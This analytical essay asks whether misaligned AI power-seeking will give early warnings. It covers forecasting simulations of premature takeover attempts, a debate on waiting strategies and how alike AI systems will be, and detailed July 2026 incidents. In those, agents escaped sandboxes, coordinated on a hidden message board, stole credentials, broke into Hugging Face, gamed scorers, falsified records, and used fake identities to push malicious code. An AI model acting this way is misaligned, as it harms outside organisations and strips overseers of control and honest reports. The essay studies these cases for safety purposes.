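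Going from 10 AIs to 1,000 only about doubles *c*, so the spread of the guesses often matters more than the number of AIs. If the standard deviation were 1 year instead of 2, the first of a thousand attacks would come at about 6.8 years. titotal thinks his spread is generous to the AIs, because people's estimates on comparable questions vary much more.

A second version releases the AIs one after another over five years. Later AIs need less preparation (the true figure falls from 10 years to 1) and forecast better (the standard deviation falls from 3 years to 1). Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years after the start and was 7.6 years premature. The weaker AIs are released first, and some of them forecast so badly that they attack before the good forecasters exist.

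titotal also found a case in which a late and accurate AI wins. He spread the releases over 50 years, let the true preparation time fall from 100 years to 1, and let the standard deviation fall from 10 years to 0.1. An AI from the very beginning whose guess is three standard deviations too low still plans to wait 70 years. An AI released in year 50 needs about one year and knows it, so it attacks around year 51 and is ready. When titotal shortened the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the same early mistake led to an attack around year 40, and the first attack was premature again. So the late AI wins only if capabilities improve quickly compared with the size of the early errors. He considers this unlikely, and adds that decades of plotting would at least give people a long time to discover the plotters.

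He presents the model as an illustration, not a prediction, and it leaves out a lot. It assumes that every AI wants to take over the world. If misaligned systems are rare, there will be fewer guesses and the first attempt will come later, though there will also be many well-behaved systems to help deal with it. The model also assumes that the AIs make only one kind of mistake and are right on average. If real systems tend to be overconfident, as the coding experiments suggest, their guesses will all shift earlier. With an average guess of 8 years instead of 10, the first of a thousand attacks would come at about 1.5 years.

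### When the AIs share their errors

The simulation also draws each guess separately, as if the AIs had nothing in common, but a thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake. titotal's essay does not include this case, and the extension that follows is only illustrative.

Split each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own, and let *r* be the correlation between any two AIs' guesses. The shared part moves every guess up or down together, and it averages out to zero over many runs. Only the individual part can make one AI act earlier than the others, and its standard deviation is √(1 − *r*) times the original. The average first attack therefore comes at

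mean − *c* × standard deviation × √(1 − *r*).

With 1,000 AIs and a correlation of 0.9, this is 10 − 3.24 × 2 × 0.316, or about 8 years.

| Number of AIs | Correlation between guesses | Average first attack (years) | Chance that no AI attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.5 | practically zero |
| 10 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 8.3 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.0 | about 14% |

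A thousand AIs that are this much alike give about as early a warning as four independent ones. More copies hardly help, since even a million would lower the average only to about 6.9 years, the same as ten independent AIs. Results also vary a lot between runs. In some, all the AIs are too optimistic and attack early, at nearly the same time. In about one run in seven, they all guess too high and there is no warning.

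The correlation to expect is hard to estimate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer 568 forecasting questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. In the extended simulation, a correlation of 0.77 would put the first of a thousand attacks at about 6.9 years. But 0.77 is probably too high for this purpose. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters who reasoned quite differently would show some correlation.

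Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at which wrong answer a model chose. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by random guessing. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If the same is true of judgements about people, early warnings will get scarcer as systems improve, because the systems will vary less.

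This evidence has limits too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard for almost every model, so some agreement between models is to be expected. Estimates of how much they agree beyond that can change drastically with the baseline a researcher chooses. Mistakes about exam questions are also quite different from mistakes about whether an engineer reads the logs.

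### How alike early systems will be

Hubinger argues that advanced systems will closely resemble one another, partly because training the first one will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies. He expects most other organisations to buy access or adapt a copy, and the few that train their own to imitate what has already worked. Developers will also use the first system to help build the next. He concludes that a warning about deliberate deception is unlikely. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, all the systems in use will be deceptive in the same way, and they can wait and act together when people cannot recover.

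titotal expects the opposite. He thinks that developers will train many very different AIs, and that even rational ones could not rely on each other, because any of them might turn out to be rash. If Hubinger is right, the thousand guesses in the simulation become something like one guess, which is as likely to be too late as too early.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the critic in that exchange, asked in what respect the systems would be alike. Systems with the same basic design might receive different final training for different jobs, and he thought this could affect their alignment. He also asked why misaligned systems would have the same wrong goals. Hubinger replied that copies obviously would, that further training would mostly preserve the goals a system already had, and that a deceptive system helping to build its successor could pass its goals on. Carlsmith also expects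 the alignment of copies to be highly correlated, and thinks some correlation will persist between generations and between companies. But he notes that copies might each want power for themselves, as clones of a selfish person would.

One recent result suggests that a model's successors do not reliably inherit its behaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had AI agents do business with each other and counted misaligned emails, such as those that made false claims, manipulated the recipient or proposed collusion. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent depending on the model. Versions from the same family typically differed by about 10 percentage points, while the averages of different families differed by only about 2. The comparison is rough, because averages vary less than the figures behind them and some models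 sent very few emails, but it fits Shah's picture better than Hubinger's. However, all the models misbehaved to some extent, each sending at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs.

Shah listed several ways people could get a warning. A system could fail through incompetence and show what a better one would do, or it could carry out a deceptive plan badly and get caught. It could know that a replacement was coming and try something unlikely to work. A person or another AI could also expose it. Shah thought that similarity between systems affected only exposure by another AI. Hubinger disagreed about two of the others. He argued that systems acting together are harder to catch through one system's blunder, and that a system has less to lose from replacement if its successor will share its goals. The second point also weakens the case for expecting long shots, because *S* stays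 high for a system that expects its successor to carry on its work.

Shah concluded that warnings would be missing only if the systems' combined abilities jumped suddenly from barely managing any deception to coordinating a takeover. Kokotajlo disagreed. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to know whether one can take over yet. All three could grow gradually, but if the last two arrive first, no system will try to take over until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt will work. He compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors who dislike their captain keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

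Kokotajlo's argument depends mostly on the order in which abilities arrive, which is the subject of premise 1. It does not really depend on likeness either. If every system could judge its chances well, there would be no warning of a takeover, however varied the systems were. A thousand identical systems would still give a clear warning if they all judged badly in the same direction. Likeness does make a warning less likely, because it removes the outliers that would otherwise act first.

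Shah accepted that people might never see a failed attempt to take over the world, but he didn't think this mattered much. People deceive each other all the time without being able to take over anything, and he expected AI systems to do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a system that tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money would usually lose the money and get shut down, so a competent system would avoid such tricks too, unless it could get what it wanted before anyone noticed.

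Shah then gave some rough probabilities, assuming no sudden jump in ability and no solution to the problem before capable systems were doing a lot of work. He put the chance of minor incidents at 95 percent, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug knowing that its owner would disapprove. He gave 90 percent to offences comparable to embezzlement, 60 percent to major ones such as blowing up a building, and 20 percent to a failed attempt to take over the world. These are one person's guesses, but the order makes sense because small offences need less power and failing at them usually has milder consequences.

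### Systems that wait

A cautious system could know that its estimate is unreliable and wait until it is almost certain to win. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, and that a visible disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI.

titotal accepts that some AIs would wait, but sees no reason why all of them would. Waiting has its own risks, since people may discover the plan, or a rival AI with other goals may get there first. An AI that cares enormously about the prize might even accept a one-in-a-million chance. He also suspects that less capable AIs would be the most desperate, because they know that better ones will replace them.

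His simulation can show how widespread the caution would have to be. If 990 of the thousand AIs wait forever and the other ten are ordinary guessers, the first attack still comes at 6.9 years on average. If all but three wait, it comes at 8.3 years. To delay the average first attack to year 10, each of a thousand independent AIs would have to wait about six and a half years longer than it thought necessary. Developers replace their models so often that few systems could count on having that much time.

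But this reply depends on the AIs differing in temperament, and they could share caution as widely as they share errors. Many of the models in the contract experiment became more cautious after costly failures. If most copies of a model are equally cautious, there may be no rash minority to expose the others. Replacing such copies often would not force them to act either, if each expected its successor to have the same goals.

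An agent that is cautious about taking over the world might still try to use a login key it finds in a shared file. It may want the key only for a task that ends in a few days, so it has no long-term plan to protect and little to lose if the key doesn't work. Small attempts like this are the kind that theory gives most reason to expect from early systems, and they are also the easiest for people to stop.

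## What AI agents did in the incidents of July 2026

In 2023, Hadshar found no public case of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, and laboratory findings from 2024 and 2025 came mostly from simulated users and staged tasks. In July 2026, agents acted against real organisations. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Less than two weeks later, agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar episodes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that both companies had accidentally connected their tests to the internet and that Meta's model then exploited a flaw at another company.

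OpenAI and AISI were both measuring how well models can hack, and both had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict the models. The evidence of misalignment is therefore whom the agents targeted, what they were trying to get, and how they expected people to respond, rather than the hacking itself.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag, and the rules allow it to use only the given flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and ran each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.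 The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

The first signs came two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training its models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that, on 8 May, had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the shared package store that agents install software from. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own, using the store as a message board.

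By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly using what they had read on the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders of the July security response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

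The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their traffic brought the store down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an account and other changes that the agents had made without permission. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator control. A fresh copy of the store went online on 6 July, and the replacement also happened to erase the message board. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests and began launching tens of thousands of agents.

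By the following day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board in the rebuilt store. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them.

The intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. They combined exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, gain administrator-level access to part of its network and download four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday 13 July.

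On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, but the company did not know which model was responsible. It treated the operator as an attacker and reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

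On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials while responding to its break-in, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

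### The scorer the agents imagined

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on their study of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

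Most of this effort went into fooling a check that did not exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary by one of the three, reports that the agents found a universal cheat within the first four hours. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could submit the right flag for any task and earn full marks without attacking anything. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the given flaw, which OpenAI's version did not do.

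The agents therefore spent days looking for a way to make the cheat look honest. Some tried to swap the program they had to attack for an easier one. Others tried to interfere with the scorer or alter the records of their own actions. An agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because agents hoped to find there records of earlier test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and hoped only to find something useful.

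METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
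| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. In a rougher classification by main reason, about 60 percent of agents were trying to understand the scorer and 30 percent were trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

The agents rarely considered people in their plans. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human attention. In one of the clearest cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a temporary network diagnostic. Another chose a stolen credential because the account looked well established, which made its request for data more likely to succeed. Agents falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, but every example METR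 found was a small and obvious test. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, the reasons they gave were about the scorer.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted that external systems were out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Agents' scruples could also be selective. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and it sought consent from the other agents on the board. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed, although it was working from a computer that agents had hacked.

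No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its job. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user."

The investigation had serious limits. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, so it left out the training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The researchers could not run the main model themselves, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published account, though METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

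The transcripts were also so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read them. These AI readers, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, the reader that wrote up the fake network diagnostic did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR also could not rule out that its AI readers had lied. These problems make the finding about deceiving people less certain than the finding about the scorer. Agents discussed the scorer so often that even a careless reader could hardly miss it, but such a reader could miss a few serious attempts to deceive people among a thousand transcripts. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression as METR, which adds a little support.

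### Fake identities at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to find a target, such as a protected piece of data. In late July, it did 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol did 35. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But most of the activity came from one long effort by a single agent, so the rate of serious misbehaviour was probably lower than one in five.

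That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The agents in these runs also cooperated, as OpenAI's agents had. One left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents reused them.

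AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. This solved its immediate problem but also alerted the people who could switch it off, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

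Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI thinks the agent was mainly being persistent at a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But the error doesn't explain every case, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had all the information they needed.

AISI does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The institute's technical report calls the targets "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which leaves open what the agent believed. If it thought that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat people outside a test. Gemini's conduct was similarly hard to interpret when it took a contrived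 situation for a puzzle.

This doubt applies less to OpenAI's agents. One of them wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

### Power-seeking or reward hacking

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's incident is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". In its later reports, it still treats cheating as a main cause. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Scientific American a similar explanation of AISI's incident. She sees an old problem in machine learning, made worse by people who built agents to hack and put them in flawed or permissive settings. She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides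 those people's decisions.

There is good evidence for the view that the agents simply kept trying when they could not solve a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

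Training had encouraged this kind of probing. In one case OpenAI found afterwards, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the experimental model.

Failure also had little consequence for the agents, since one that got an error could try something else. Fortune (2026) reports that of about 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, most "failed" and "went nowhere". Theory predicts that attempts are most likely under these conditions.

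Reward hacking can also involve power-seeking. An agent that steals credentials to improve its test score is doing both, because the score is its goal and gaining power is its way of reaching it. Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking leaves the goal open, so the goal can be a higher test score or, as with the battery agent, meeting a deadline. The AISI agent's fake identities also count as power-seeking, since they were a way of gaining influence over a maintainer.

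Many of OpenAI's agents went further and gathered access before they had any particular use for it, which is close to a textbook case of power-seeking. Two-thirds of those in METR's sample were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another found credentials for a cloud-computing service, saw that the board had no rule against using them, and reasoned that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

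It is harder to find evidence that any agent wanted power for a lasting aim of its own. An agent would normally want to keep running, yet several ended their runs early so that a hidden script could report back to the group on how the scorer worked. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but it agreed after others pressed it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway because it had already seen the flag.

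Sacrifices like this also don't fit reward hacking very well, since the agent that made one could not expect a better score from it. OpenAI thinks the tendency to cooperate came from training in which agents worked together using an approved communication tool. On this account, the agents learned that helping other agents was rewarded, and they kept doing it where nobody had approved it.

The agents could keep power as a group even when individual agents lost it. Agents that were about to finish passed their notes to others with more time. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control. No single agent had to plan that far ahead, so someone who looks for power-seeking only in individual agents protecting their own futures could miss power that builds up this way.

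On balance, the incidents support premise 2. The agents sought power by means their designers did not intend, though mostly to improve a test score. OpenAI has called its incident a "warning shot", mainly because it showed that agents can get around technical controls and do dangerous things that nobody directed. The incident also fits Carlsmith's narrower sense of the term, because people saw the misaligned power-seeking and could still shut the agents down. But it is a warning about agents that will do almost anything to finish a task, and it provides little evidence about agents that would hide an aim for years.

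### How far ahead the agents looked

OpenAI's agents had a detailed model of the scorer but hardly any model of the people around it. They ran experiments on the scorer, argued about what it would read and warned newcomers not to look at a flag that might disqualify them. Much of what they believed about it was wrong, but those beliefs shaped most of what they did. But they also sent so much traffic through the package store that it crashed, which led to a security investigation, and they planned their cheating openly in reasoning that OpenAI recorded. When Hugging Face shut them out, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance and decided to wait for it to recover.

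METR suggests that one reason agents might ignore the record of their own reasoning is that they may have learned that scorers don't look at it. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write there. If so, the agents had learned about the checks that affected their rewards but little about who else might be reading it.

This is what premise 1 predicts, if the premise is about planning rather than knowledge. The agent that vetoed the email clearly knew that people can object to manipulation. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board for a while in case too many agents used it and the service fixed the flaw, so it was at least thinking about how the other side might react. But such thoughts rarely changed what the agents did.

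The AISI agent is harder to reconcile with the premise. It planned around a particular person, invented other people to influence that person, and changed its story when someone objected. The difference may be that OpenAI's agents thought they had to get past a program to get a passing score, while the AISI agent needed approval from a human maintainer. If so, the AISI agent still had only local awareness, since it planned for the maintainer's reaction but not for the security staff who would see its traffic.

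Even so, the order in premise 1 now looks less clear-cut, because an agent can evidently try to manipulate one person before it plans for how an institution will respond. This agent's attempt resembled the sordid stumble, in which a system's early lies are too clumsy to work. If it had lied somewhat better, it might have got the code approved and still used Tor, and AISI would then have caught it only after it had done some damage.

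### What people noticed, and when

Premise 3 requires that people notice the attempts and that most of them fail. The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing on their test, and OpenAI calls the whole effort a "failed metagame", meaning a failed attempt to get a better score by reasoning about the scoring. But the attack partly succeeded in gaining access, since the agents had access to parts of another company's network for about two days.

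Human action was only part of what ended the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR could not find out why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity had therefore already fallen a long way when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. If the others had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger and better organised group on Monday morning.

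People noticed parts of the problem long before they understood it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in about eight weeks after the late-May observation and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, when responders already knew about the message board. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days but saw it as an attack by an unknown outsider. The public knew for several days in July that an AI system had broken into a company before anyone learned that its operator had never intended it.

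An attempt is also clumsy if people could easily have stopped it. OpenAI says that a monitoring system it has since introduced, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already seen this behaviour when it improved its monitors. Still, the agents wrote down what they were doing in plain terms, so catching them should not have been especially hard. OpenAI had similar monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the failure common to all the summer's incidents.

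AISI's case fits premise 3 better. The maintainer rejected the code, the institute found no evidence of real harm, and its staff stopped the runs soon after they noticed something wrong. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier.

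Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, pointed out that agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He thinks the behaviour is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one company's training, especially since developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Its spread across developers mildly supports premise 3, because it gives people more chances to notice the behaviour.

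Any list of known incidents leaves out the attempts that nobody noticed. AISI has begun checking its past tests for similar behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records in late July and found that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more accounts during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the agents had only read what was there, so the owners would have had little to notice.

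## Whether a failed attempt would be dismissed as a bug

Premise 4 requires observers to recognize a clumsy attempt as misaligned power-seeking. The clumsiness makes this harder because a failed attempt looks like a stupid mistake, and engineers usually deal with those by building something smarter. At the battery company, the head of engineering might conclude that a better agent would have known that finance reads the bills. She would be right, but a better agent could use that knowledge either to ask for permission or to keep each bill small enough to avoid notice.

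### Why more intelligence looks like the cure

Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings whether or not they are better aligned. He adds that people may wrongly conclude from the drop in warnings that developers have solved the old problems, or that the problems came from a "lack of intelligence rather than alignment".

In Bostrom's story of driverless trucks and military drones, people have good evidence for this conclusion, since smarter systems do have fewer accidents. Bostrom also lists what would count against anyone who still objected: alarmists have a record of false predictions, large industries depend on the technology, and the new system has passed careful tests. A reasonable person would give weight to the false predictions and the test results. The mistake is to assume that the trend will continue once systems can plan around people.

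To help tell clumsy attempts from Bostrom's accidents, investigators could ask of any incident whether the rest of the system's plan would have been acceptable without its mistake. A drone that fires on innocent people has misjudged its target, so better judgement would have prevented the whole event. The battery agent was ignorant only about finance, which explains why people caught it but not why it took the keys.

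### Telling a fault from a disposition

An isolated fault depends on a particular detail, such as a missing spending limit, and disappears when someone corrects that detail. A system with a general disposition to take whatever access helps it would misbehave in many places, for different immediate reasons. An engineer can rarely tell which of these caused a single incident without other evidence.

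The most obvious evidence that a failed attempt was more than a bug is recurrence in different settings. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, which *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins 2026) summarises. Its agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. But OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to hack when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, so any disposition they have to break in depends heavily on their circumstances.

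It is also informative when a behavior persists after a repair. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about two days of the company repairing the package store. The store may have had several holes, of which OpenAI had closed only one, but that wouldn't explain why the agents went looking for another.

A related sign is that a system finds another way to reach the same goal. In July, one agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package store. An ordinary faulty program tends to repeat the same error, whereas this agent changed its method and kept its objective. That objective may have been only to finish a task, so this is better evidence that the agent tends to get around obstacles than that it has any lasting aim.

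Finally, a system may acknowledge in its reasoning that it is breaking a rule, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they noted that outside systems were off limits. This makes an innocent misunderstanding much less likely. If the battery agent had written that the accounts belonged to other teams but the deadline was Monday, the engineers would have known that it was not confused about who owned them. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because models sometimes rationalise what training has taught them to do, and an agent that admits to breaking a rule may believe it is in a simulation where the rule protects nobody.

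### How much each incident should count

Suppose that, before any incident, the head of engineering thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that her agents have a general disposition to take access they have no permission to use. That is a probability of 20 percent. Suppose also that each incident is twice as likely if the disposition exists as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to double the odds for each independent incident:

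odds after *n* incidents = (1/4) × 2ⁿ.

After one incident the odds are 1 to 2, or 33 percent. She should take the possibility more seriously, but an isolated fault is still the more likely explanation. After four independent incidents the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

This calculation depends heavily on the incidents being independent. If all four happened because someone had given the agents broken tasks, and any one of them made the other three practically certain, they count as one incident and the probability stays at 33 percent. Most real cases will fall between full independence and this. The middle column of the table assumes that the first incident doubles the odds and that each later one multiplies them by only 1.2, because it partly repeats the same cause.

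| Incidents | Independent | Partly shared cause | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 46% | 33% |

An incident that shows several of the signs above should count for more. If an agent acknowledges the rule, breaks it, and finds a new route after engineers block the first, the incident might be eight times as likely under a general disposition as under a bug. One such incident would raise the head of engineering's estimate of the probability of a general disposition from 20 percent to 67 percent, as much as three ordinary incidents would.

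The number of runs matters too. If a fault affects one run in 10,000, a company that runs 50,000 agents has a better than 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so the company learns almost nothing from a single occurrence. It needs to know how often the behaviour occurs, and on which tasks. News reports seldom include that information, and a developer that does not monitor its tests may not have it either.

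The incidents of July 2026 were only partly independent. The testers at OpenAI and AISI had turned off the usual safeguards, many of the tasks were impossible or looked impossible to the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. But most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests came from another company's model, and faulty tasks do not explain all of them. The two incidents together should therefore be treated as stronger evidence than one incident but weaker evidence than two independent ones.

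A shared cause doesn't always excuse the agents. If broken tasks caused all four incidents, the engineer has learned quite a lot about how her agents behave on broken tasks, though little about how they behave on ordinary ones. Her customers will give the agents plenty of broken tasks.

### How organisations read near misses

Few organisations do this arithmetic, and research on accidents suggests that many feel safer after a narrow escape. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights.

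In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the Challenger accident with the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, which was struck by insulating foam 17 years later. In both cases, experts had seen the problem for years and repeatedly decided that it was safe to fly. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, partly because of how the evidence reached them.

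Some signals were mixed. A shuttle flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had understood and fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because the damage had occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur. Still others became routine, because damage occurred so often that engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

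Vaughan's earlier book on Challenger describes a cycle that NASA repeated. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one of the fixes, a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

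Senior officials knew about the O-rings, but they relied on the project engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. The formal review before each flight passed the engineers' conclusions upwards and ended up confirming them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, although nobody had to hide anything for it to happen. Something similar happened at OpenAI between May and July, when word of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders of the July response.

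Even with schedules adding to the pressure, NASA stopped flights to repair problems that were clearly a threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. It did not thoroughly analyze the ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Clumsy attempts by AI agents to gain power are likely to be ambiguous too, especially if they do little damage.

The comparison is imperfect. Vaughan studied two cases that ended in disaster, and organisations that handled warnings properly tend not to attract such studies. Unlike an O-ring, an AI system might also change its behaviour in response to inspection, which would make a run of months without an incident even less reassuring than a run of safe flights.

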